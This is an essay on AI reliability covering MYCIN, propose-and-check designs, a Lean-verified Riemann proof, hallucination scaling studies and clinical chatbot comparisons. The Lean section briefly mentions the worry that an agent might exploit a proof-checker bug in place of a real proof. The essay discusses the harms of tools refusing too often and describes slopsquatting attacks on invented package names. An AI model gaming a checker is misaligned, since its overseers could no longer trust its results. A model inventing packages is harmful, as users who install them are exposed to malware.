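MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To find out whether the organism was *Pseudomonas*, it looked for rules with that conclusion and tried to establish their conditions. If another rule could establish a condition, it tried that rule next. Otherwise it asked the doctor, who could type "WHY" to see the rule that had prompted the question. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the builders' 1984 book, the program had 120 organisms on its list and usually asked 50 or 60 questions.

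*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the computer program MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases. MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. Eight outside specialists then rated these recommendations and the treatment each patient had received, without knowing where each came from or that a computer program was involved.

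| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases with majority approval (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

Raters judged MYCIN's treatment acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists. This is a strong result for a 1970s program, but MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on ten cases. The ratings also partly reflect the raters' preferences about treatment. The highest-rated specialist missed at least one treatable organism, although the lowest-rated specialist missed none. In the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed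 penicillin alone, and at least half of the raters wanted a different or broader choice.

The builders never tested MYCIN on hospital wards. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of their book, attributes this to "mundane reasons" largely unrelated to the quality of its advice. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take half an hour or an hour. Most doctors were satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, so few would have gone to that trouble. Two of the project's medical experts were also leaving Stanford, money to extend the rules was hard to find, and the researchers wanted to move on to other problems.

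By late 1978 they had stopped developing the program. Within five years its knowledge was badly out of date, largely because a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections.

### Letting a powerful model propose and a limited tool check

The Stanford group's next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors give chemotherapy according to written plans and went into limited use at the university's cancer clinic in May 1981. Doctors used it to fill in a form they already had to complete, and a session at the terminal lasted five to seven minutes. In one experimental version, the doctor entered a treatment plan first, and the program interrupted only if that plan was significantly worse than its own.

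The same division of work suits a language model, which can propose an answer for a limited tool to accept or reject. A model can draft a prescription that a drug-interaction checker then screens, or a legal memo whose citations are then looked up in a database. The database lookup would have caught the nonexistent cases that lawyers submitted in 2023, but it would not catch a real case that doesn't support the point it is cited for.

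This design works best where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, deciding whether some numbers in a large set add up to a given total can take an enormous search, but checking a proposed selection takes only a few additions. Even a very unreliable model then doesn't make the final answers unreliable, though its mistakes slow the system down and leave some questions unanswered.

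A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers changes this. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and a checker passes every right answer and one in a hundred wrong answers. On average 60.4 answers pass, of which 0.4 are wrong, so the error rate among answers given falls from 40% to about 0.7%. But developers often let a model try again after a rejection. If the model cannot answer a question and makes a hundred attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one wrong answer passes, assuming the checker's mistakes are independent. A checker that is good enough for one attempt can be much too weak when the model is allowed many.

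### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of code

Mathematics has the strictest checkers, and they were put to a very large test in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to produce a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. It is the claim that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

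Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code, with no readable paper. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No person could check that much by reading it. But the code is in Lean, a programming language for stating theorems and writing out every step of their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones and a few basic axioms. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

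The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four points:

1. **The formal statement is the right one.** It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.
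2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 modules and no errors.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem. This rules out a proof of something else under the same name.
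4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it. Sutherland also confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in the conclusion as an assumption.

Software carried out most of this work, but people still had to decide whether the formal statement was the intended one. A slightly wrong statement can be true for an irrelevant reason. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, which don't include negatives. A formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis must exclude the trivial zeros, which lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. A version that failed to exclude them would be false, and one that excluded too many other zeros might be easy to prove. A proof checker cannot determine whether a version matches the hypothesis mathematicians have meant since 1859. Experts could determine this by reading the statement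 because it is short and the definitions behind it are well known.

The kernel can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a brief spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner has not seen an agent try this unprompted. Developers responded by writing more checkers, since two programs by different people are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also wrote one, con-leche, which has been formally proved correct. Something still has to check that proof, but a mistake would now have to get past several separate programs.

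Torres notes that a successful check doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Mathematicians may take years to extract the ideas, but they have good reason to trust the result. On the same day, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis, written by a person for people to read. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

Some mathematicians now wait for software to verify a proof before they announce the result. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with its results fully formulated in the proof-checking language Lean. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Alpöge, published three results with Lean proofs and held back a fourth because its verification had not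 finished.

Few questions in medicine and law fit this design. A program can check a dose calculation or confirm that a case exists. But nobody has formally defined what makes a treatment best for a particular patient, so a proof checker has nothing to compare the answer with.

### Objections and replies

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that expert systems such as MYCIN were "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend and usually failed to detect when they had reached their limits. If a doctor entered a bacterium discovered after the program was finished, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response", an appropriate way to decline. But if the doctor entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would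 probably die of untreated diarrhoea first. MYCIN also accepted McCarthy's entry that a sample of amniotic fluid came from a male patient.

A tool like MYCIN can reject unknown words and still give bad advice about a case that it can describe but lacks adequate rules for. McCarthy himself replied that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. Relying on the physician is reasonable for a tool that advises experts, but not for one that acts alone or advises patients. Designers can add checks, such as rejecting a record of amniotic fluid from a man, but they must think of each one in advance.

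Testing is also less complete than the third premise suggests. *Major Lessons from This Work* estimates that if MYCIN covered six candidate organisms out of 120, it could in theory reach about a billion combinations, although far fewer make medical sense. MYCIN's builders tested it on a good sample of several hundred cases. They could also read its rules, which is a real advantage. If specialists objected to treating a certain infection with penicillin alone, the builders could find the responsible rule and change it. Nobody can yet correct a language model so directly. The interaction checker, which only looks up pairs in a table, comes much closer to what the premise describes.

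Keeping rules current takes a lot of work, as MYCIN's rapid ageing showed. Its builders called getting experts' knowledge into the program the "critical bottleneck", and they needed one person with authority over all the rules to keep them consistent. There is less work when an institution already maintains the rules, as with court rules and tax tables. ONCOCIN's designers chose chemotherapy partly because hospitals had already written the treatment plans down. A language model could also draft updates for an expert to approve, which would apply the propose-and-check design to the checker's own rules.

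The hardest objection to answer is that refusing to help also does harm. MYCIN's builders started the project because they had found considerable evidence that doctors often choose antibiotics badly. In the 1979 evaluation, the human prescribers missed a treatable organism seven times, five of them in a case of tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN never reached the wards, so it prevented no such mistakes. Doctors also have to treat meningitis before the laboratory has identified the organism, so waiting for certainty is dangerous.

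Defenders of limited tools can reply that when a tool declines to answer, the patient still has a doctor. This reply is convincing in a teaching hospital with a specialist on call but weak in a rural clinic at night. The first premise therefore depends on who else can answer the question as well as on the question's subject. A tool with the same error rate in both places could suit the hospital well but be too cautious for the clinic.

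## Do errors decline with size and training?

The case for a limited tool is weaker if the errors of general-purpose models are disappearing. Those errors depend on how much a model knows and how often it guesses when it doesn't know, which a single error rate doesn't separate. Models' knowledge has grown quickly and fairly steadily, but guessing has increased in some releases and decreased in others, and a model's size doesn't reliably predict how often it guesses.

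### Early warnings

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) compared older and newer models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The larger and more heavily tuned models got more questions right, but they also gave wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided. They still made some mistakes on easy questions, so users could not avoid errors by asking only those.

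OpenAI's 2025 system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini includes results on PersonQA, a closed-book test of questions about people. The older model o1 had a hallucination rate of 16%, while o3 had 33% and o4-mini 48%. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% compared with 47%, so it had apparently learned more facts and also guessed more often.

Neither result proved to be a general rule. OpenAI's next reasoning model made far fewer errors than o3 on biographies written without web search. Zhou and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-4, and developers have since had good reason to reduce guessing.

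### Size and knowledge on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience measures knowledge and guessing on the same questions. In its launch analysis in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues compared open-weight models, whose sizes are public because anyone can download them. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. For example, Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than versions of Kimi K2, a larger Chinese model, which the researchers attributed to Llama's low hallucination rate.

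The leading closed models also differed more in how often they guessed than in accuracy. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. Of the questions they did not answer correctly, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% and Grok 4 to 64%. Out of 100 questions, that is about 49 wrong answers from GPT-5 and 39 from Grok 4.

A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model's answers reliable if the model can answer few questions correctly. Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had a rate of 26%, but it got 16 questions in 100 right and about 22 wrong, so more than half of its answers were false. In later standings from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the first version of the test, 1%. A model that small can't answer much of the test correctly, so it must have declined to answer almost every question.

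Models' knowledge has grown fast since the launch. On the first version of the test, the highest accuracy rose from 39% to 57% in April 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first, and to 67% in September with Claude Fable 5.1. The best net score rose 39 points, from 4.8 to 44, with GPT-6 Astra. Changes of grader can explain only a little of these gains. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a net score of 40 when it first tested the model in June and later listed it at 43 on the same version of the test, so a difference of two or three points between dates means little.

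Larger models are probably part of the reason, though the leading companies rarely publish sizes. One exception is Grok 4, which Elon Musk said has three trillion parameters.

OpenAI's models improved in both respects. GPT-5's scores at launch imply a net score of about −10, and it gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44. Its accuracy was no higher than the third-placed model's 65%, so it gave at most about 21 wrong answers per 100 questions.

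### Successive releases

Comparing a model with its immediate predecessor makes it easier to see which of the two things changed. The table shows three such pairs on the first version of the test, with the changes in right and wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

| Older and newer model | Hallucination rate | Right answers per 100 | Wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% → 50% | about the same | about 18 fewer |
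| Claude Opus 4.8 → Claude Opus 5 | 36% → 50% | 9 or 10 more | 2 or 3 more |
| Claude Fable 5 → Claude Fable 5.1 | 64% → 73% | about 2 more | about 2 more |

Google first increased its model's knowledge and then reduced its guessing. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 14 points above Grok 4's. But when Gemini 3 Pro didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 88% of the time instead of declining to answer.

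Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut that rate to 50% with about the same accuracy, 53%. The error rate among answers given fell from about 44% to 31%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) adds that the price per token stayed the same and that the new model used only about 2% more tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) across a full set of tests. The lower error rate at similar accuracy is the best evidence in the record that a developer can greatly reduce guessing without adding knowledge, presumably by changing the post-training.

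Anthropic's releases showed the opposite trend. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points, presumably of net score, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Both changes are possible only if accuracy rose by nine or ten points. The exact hallucination rate is doubtful, because Artificial Analysis later listed Opus 5 with an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37, which implies a rate of about 60%. At either rate, the model answered more questions correctly but was more likely to guess when it didn't know the answer.

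Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy rose slightly with Fable 5.1, from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the model also gave about as many additional wrong answers as right ones, so the net score stayed level. The older model was therefore better for anyone who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one. These figures include some answers from an Opus model, because Anthropic passes it the questions that its safety systems flag. This happened in about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 across its whole index.

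GPT-6.1 Terra made far fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Terra in OpenAI's own comparison, but the comparison can't show whether the newer model knew more, declined to answer more often or wrote less.

The Gemini 4 models' much lower hallucination rates come from version 1.1 of the test, so they can't be compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50%. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 on Artificial Analysis' page and an accuracy of no more than 66%, so it got at most about 18 questions in 100 wrong. Fable 5.1 got about 22 in 100 wrong, though it was slightly more accurate than Opus 5.5. Even within one company, the model with the most correct answers doesn't always have the fewest wrong ones. These results predate the November 2026 releases of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

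### Knowing the subject and knowing the details

A new release usually changes the training data, the post-training and perhaps the size at once. Controlled studies can better separate the effects of these changes, but most use open-weight models, often much smaller than the ones people pay for. Of the five 2026 studies described below, only one includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and newer versions have since replaced those models.

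That study, *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tested 25 models, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4. Software picks a random subject from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three specific details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be occupation, place of birth and children. The software first checks whether the answer fits the subject's Wikipedia description at all and, if it does, checks the three details.

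Small models often described the wrong thing altogether. Models of 8 to 32 billion parameters failed the first check on about 55% of the answers they attempted, compared with about 12% for the large commercial models. Details improved less, with the share that failed the check falling from about 52% to 27% in an average of the published results for each model. About 40% of the large models' answers had exactly one faulty detail, which is worrying because a reader who judges an answer by whether it sounds broadly right could easily miss the error.

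However, the comparison is a little unfair to the large models. The software checks details only for subjects a model has recognised, and large models recognise more of the obscure subjects, whose details are harder to get right. It also counts a missing detail as a wrong one, so some of these failures are omissions rather than false statements.

The study also included two models with similar knowledge that differed in how often they declined to answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are almost the same size, and each gave a suitable description for 38.8% of subjects. Llama declined 31% of the questions and described the wrong thing in 30%, while Gemma declined fewer than 3% and described the wrong thing in 59%. Among the larger models, GPT-5 declined 10% and Claude Opus 4.1 declined 37%, so the larger models showed no common trend with size either.

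### Wrong answers when the right one was close

A model can give a wrong answer even when it has the fact. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and, on the usual "greedy" setting, writes the most likely one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) looked at the probabilities for the first token of the reply and added up those of all the tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer.

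In one example, the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral. Its possible beginnings had a total probability of about 50%, split mainly between "Saint" (24%), "C" (13%) and "St" (12%). The model instead wrote "Mos", the start of a different answer, which had a probability of 31%, higher than any single beginning of the right answer.

Yeom and colleagues count an error as a "commitment failure" if the right answer's beginnings had a total probability of at least 20%. Across nine tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, between 16% and 47% of wrong answers were of this kind, and the share rose with size. Here are the smallest and largest Llama models, each with 3,000 short questions:

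| | Llama 1B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong answers | 2,559 | 1,659 |
| Right answer had under 20% | 2,158 | 879 |
| Right answer had 20% or more | 401 | 780 |
| ...and the first token was already wrong | 84 | 170 |

The larger model made about a third fewer errors overall. Errors in which the right answer was out of reach fell by more than half, while commitment failures nearly doubled. Yeom and colleagues are right that larger models "misfire more often on what they know", even though total errors fell.

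There is also reason to doubt how many of these models had learned the answer. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model's first token fit the right answer and the reply went wrong afterwards. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", a high probability for "Adam" is poor evidence that it had learned the economist's name as the answer. The clearer cases, in which the first token was already wrong, make up only 3% to 10% of all errors. The scoring also marks an answer wrong unless it contains a listed form of the right one, so a few of the errors may be correct answers worded unusually.

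In the clearer cases, the probability of the wrong first token rose with size in tuned models, from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama and from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen, but stayed around 0.3 in their pretrained versions. Tuning seems to make large models more decisive whether or not they are right, which fits what Zhou and colleagues found in 2024.

Nobody outside the companies can repeat this measurement on closed models, because it requires the probabilities of all possible first tokens. But Yeom and colleagues cite a study by Calderon and colleagues that questioned leading models in different ways and reached a related conclusion. It found that these models' errors come more often from failing to recall a stored fact than from not having stored it. If so, better recall could remove many errors without adding any knowledge.

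### Errors that lead to more errors

A model has more chances to make errors in a long answer, and one false statement can lead to another. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that this effect gets worse as models get larger. He had Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with up to 32 billion parameters write long answers, used Claude with web search to check each claim, and estimated how the error rate changed from the start of an answer to its end.

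On one set of prompts, the smallest Qwen3 model got 63% of claims wrong at the start of an answer, compared with 11% for the largest. By the end, the smallest model's error rate had risen by 14% of its starting value, and the largest model's by 153%. The paper's title is based on this contrast, but the contrast depends on measuring the rise relative to the starting rate. These figures imply final error rates of roughly 72% for the smallest model and 28% for the largest, and the largest model was more reliable throughout.

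The rise was about 9 percentage points for the smallest model, about 23 for the one with 4 billion parameters and about 17 for the largest. The smallest model deteriorated least, perhaps because it was already performing poorly, but above that size the rise didn't keep growing.

The evidence that one error makes another more likely is better. In the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, about 29% of claims that followed a true claim were false, compared with about 50% of those that followed a false one. For the smallest model, the figures were about 74% and 80%. A hard subject could produce the same pattern by making every claim in an answer more likely to be false. Chakrabarti tried to allow for this by looking only at answers with both true and false claims, and the effect remained.

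He also experimented with using a stronger model to adjust a weaker model's choice of next token after the weaker one had started to go wrong. The adjustment avoided tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly, and it reduced the false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. This isn't a practical remedy, because anyone with the stronger model could ask it the question instead. But the result suggests that many later errors are avoidable even when the model's knowledge stays the same.

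Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, was also less sensitive to these later errors. Its scores were about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for those that began a run. A checker that relies on uncertainty may therefore catch the first mistake in a long answer and miss the ones that build on it.

### Training that damages old knowledge

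More training does not always increase a model's knowledge. Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own material. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects a model's existing knowledge. They trained small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 8,000 questions the models could already answer and 8,000 they could not. Throughout training, they tested the models on other questions that the models could answer beforehand but were not trained on.

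Accuracy on held-out questions first rose to 93% as the model got used to the format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not drop when the model was trained only on facts it already knew, so the new facts caused the drop, rather than fine-tuning itself.

The damage was greatest when new names resembled old ones. Kaplan and colleagues invented places such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and taught the model which country each was in. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. With a million invented places, accuracy on real ones fell by 39 points. When the names were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", accuracy fell by at most 4 points, even with a million places. A shortage of storage space would not explain this difference, since both kinds of name came with the same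 number of facts. The model seems to store similar names in overlapping ways, so changing one also changes the others.

They found two ways to limit the damage:

- **Self-distillation** keeps a copy of the model from early in the fine-tuning and penalises the new version for giving different probabilities from the copy's. The drop shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.
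- **Partial freezing** changes only the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate words to one another. Accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%, but the model learned only about 1% of the new ones. This suits a company that wants to change a model's style or format without teaching it anything.

Both methods also helped when Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and replies. Factual accuracy fell by 7.4 points with standard training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with partial freezing. It is unclear whether the leading laboratories have the same problem, because they use far larger models and probably have their own safeguards. The study is therefore more useful as a warning to organisations that fine-tune a small open model themselves.

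### Software packages that do not exist

Size may help least when a model has to detect that something doesn't exist. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, on 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others asked the model to use a package (ready-made software that programmers download from a public registry) that nobody had ever published.

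The models wrote code anyway for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 matching requests that were possible, so their problem was failing to tell when caution was needed more than a general lack of it. The table gives the share of requests for which models of different sizes wrote such baseless code.

| Request | Up to 7 billion parameters | 14 to 32 billion | 80 billion or more |
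|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory | 84% | 49% | 32% |
| Plausible but nonexistent packages and features | 88% | 71% | 61% |
| Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages only | 100% | 90% | 85% |

A model can learn from textbooks that a task is impossible, and larger models learn more from them, but no document lists the packages that don't exist. Two OpenAI models, gpt-oss 20B and 120B, are a good test because they share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The larger one did slightly better on impossible tasks, failing on 26% instead of 30%, but their failure rates on nonexistent packages and features were almost the same, at 80% and 79%.

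The overall comparison is harder to interpret. Dasu and colleagues ran models of up to 32 billion parameters in compressed form and larger ones at full precision, so some of the apparent benefit of size may come from precision. Size is evidently not the only factor, because one large model, MiniMax-M3, did much better than the rest, failing on 31% of the nonexistent packages and features. It reasons at great length before answering, and on 28 of its 361 prompts it used up its allowance without giving an answer. The study included no closed models.

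These results seem to conflict with HalluHard, in which models tended to decline questions about invented artworks and papers. Phrasing may explain much of the difference, since HalluHard asked about the invented item, whereas these requests told the model to use it. Phrasing also mattered within the coding test. Models produced baseless code for 64% of requests that sounded like routine work on internal documents, but for only 43% of those from someone who said they were learning the language. Models also fixed or questioned a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but accepted an invented JavaScript package with a normal-looking name 94% of the time.

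Attackers can exploit such mistakes through "slopsquatting", in which someone registers a package name that models tend to invent and fills the package with malicious code. Anyone who follows the model's instructions then installs it. When Dasu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 for "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that did not exist, it gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models responded to the same request as if the package existed.

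The test somewhat exaggerates this danger because the user supplied the false name. An attacker gains most from names that models invent unprompted and repeat to many people. But Dasu and colleagues cite an earlier study of 576,000 code samples, in which Spracklen and colleagues found that models often invent the same name more than once.

A simple program can look up every package name in the registry before anyone installs the package, which is a good use of a limited tool alongside a language model. The lookup would miss the roughly 43% of baseless answers that used only real code but made false claims about what it did. It also stops working once an attacker has registered the invented name, because the package then exists. A company can protect itself better by allowing only packages that its own staff have approved, though its programmers will then have to wait for approval of some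 good ones.

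## Are specialised tools more dependable in medicine and law?

Doctors can't check a choice of treatment against a list of right answers, as programmers can check a package name against a registry. Several companies offer a different safeguard, a language model built for one profession. American doctors can use OpenEvidence, which is free to them and carries advertising, or pay about $699 a year for UpToDate Expert AI, an addition to a well-known medical reference work. Both search medical literature before answering. Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that hundreds of thousands of doctors in the United States use tools of this kind. The companies market them as a remedy for the hallucinations of general-purpose models.

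In June 2026 two groups of researchers published tests of that pitch, with opposite results.

### The general-purpose models win

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, first reported their comparison as a preprint. Reviewers for the journal *Nature Medicine* asked for large changes, and the version that the journal published in June 2026 has newer models and an additional test. It compares OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on three sets of questions:

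- **Exam questions.** These are 500 items from MedQA, a public collection in the style of the American medical licensing exam.
- **HealthBench.** A panel of three AI models graded replies to 500 prompts against criteria written by doctors.
- **Real queries.** Clinicians at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, had typed these 100 questions into its private version of GPT during their work. Twelve clinicians marked the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Three of them marked each answer, without knowing which system had written it.

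The general-purpose models could search the web throughout. The researchers added the AI Overview that appears above Google's search results for the real queries, because doctors see it even if they don't want to. The first two columns of results come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the others come from the journal's *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the researchers' replies.

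| System | Exam questions right | HealthBench score (of 100) | Real queries, average mark (1–4) | Real queries declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 | 19% |

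The exam results are the least informative. Claude, the lowest-scoring general-purpose model, got 451 questions right, only three more than OpenEvidence, the better clinical tool. The questions are also public, so any of the models may have seen them in training. The timing was also unfair to the clinical tools, because the researchers collected their exam and HealthBench answers in autumn 2025 but replaced all three general-purpose models with newer versions and tested those in February 2026.

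The HealthBench gap is much larger, but OpenAI created HealthBench, and an OpenAI model came first. In the preprint, another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, did all the grading. After one reviewer objected, the researchers replaced it with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the three general-purpose models in the test. The reviewer thought this was better but still circular, and wrote that "the human evaluation should be the primary evidence". The researchers agreed and now describe HealthBench as supplementary.

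The remaining evidence comes from the 100 real queries, which the researchers added in reply to the reviews and which no model could have seen in training. All twelve graders ranked the three general-purpose models above both clinical tools, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Their marks differed by at most one point at least 89% of the time, which is easy to achieve on a four-point scale when most marks are 3 or 4.

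The marks also combine several qualities, and OpenEvidence lost most on clarity, averaging 2.84. Graders could explain a low mark in a note, and the researchers later sorted 101 of these notes by type of problem. OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers, and 15 about missing clinical content. It received four about factual errors, compared with three each for GPT-5.2 and Claude and one for Gemini. Small differences mean little because the notes were optional and the researchers categorised them afterwards. But OpenEvidence seems to have scored lower mainly because its answers were harder to read and less complete, so its marks are weak evidence of how often it hallucinates.

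UpToDate's average may depend on how graders treated its refusals. If they gave each refusal the lowest mark on every scale, its answers to the other 81 queries averaged about 3.7, slightly better than Gemini's overall average. If the average leaves refusals out, the answers it gave were worse than Gemini's on average. Declining one query in five makes a tool less useful, but a doctor who wants few wrong answers needs to know how good the other four answers are, and the overall average doesn't show this.

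### Too few queries to count rare errors

Graders could also mark an answer as containing a hallucination or harmful content. The six systems did not differ significantly on either, but the test was too small to establish that they hallucinate equally often.

The published statistics give an idea of how few answers the graders flagged. The researchers used Cochran's *Q*, which compares several systems on the same questions. If no query had more than one flagged answer, then for six systems

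*Q* = 6*S*/*N* − *N*

where *N* is the total number of flagged answers and *S* is the sum of the squares of each system's count. The reported value for hallucinations is 5.00. One flagged answer out of 600 gives exactly this value (6 × 1/1 − 1), and so do four, if two came from one system and one each from two others (6 × 6/4 − 4). The graders' notes mention four hallucinations or unsupported claims: two by OpenEvidence, one by GPT-5.2 and one by UpToDate. Larger totals can produce the same *Q*, but a handful looks likely.

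With numbers this small, even a large difference between two systems could go unnoticed. If two systems answer the same queries and one has no flagged answers, the other must have at least six for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level in an exact test. If one system hallucinated on 1% of queries and another on 3%, researchers would need to run roughly 770 queries on each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A system with no hallucinations in 100 queries could still have a true rate of 3%.

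So it is unclear from this study whether UpToDate prevented several hallucinations or none by declining 19% of queries. The study does give a rough upper limit on how often the systems hallucinated, because if any of them had invented facts in a tenth of its answers, and the graders had recognised them, the graders would have flagged far more.

### The specialised tool wins

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. It used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026, lightly reworded to protect privacy. The graders were 149 practising American doctors, who each saw questions from their own specialty. For each question, a grader compared answers from two of the four systems without knowing which systems had produced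 them. On each of five criteria, the grader chose the better answer or called the two equal.

The main result is given as a "win difference", which is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. A system that won half its comparisons, lost a quarter and tied the rest would score 25 percentage points. Here are OpenEvidence's results against the three general-purpose models combined.

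| Criterion | Text only (main test) | Citations shown | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25 | 36 | 14 |
| Clinical usefulness | 30 | 46 | 25 |
| Quality of sources | 39 | 59 | 28 |
| Completeness | 31 | 52 | 19 |
| Ease of checking | 26 | 60 | 25 |

OpenEvidence was the only system with a clear lead on any criterion in the main test. GPT-5.5 came last on all five criteria, partly because it wrote less. Its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons, and graders tended to find longer answers more accurate and complete. When OpenEvidence's answer was the shorter one, its lead on accuracy shrank but was still 17 points, so length alone does not explain its lead.

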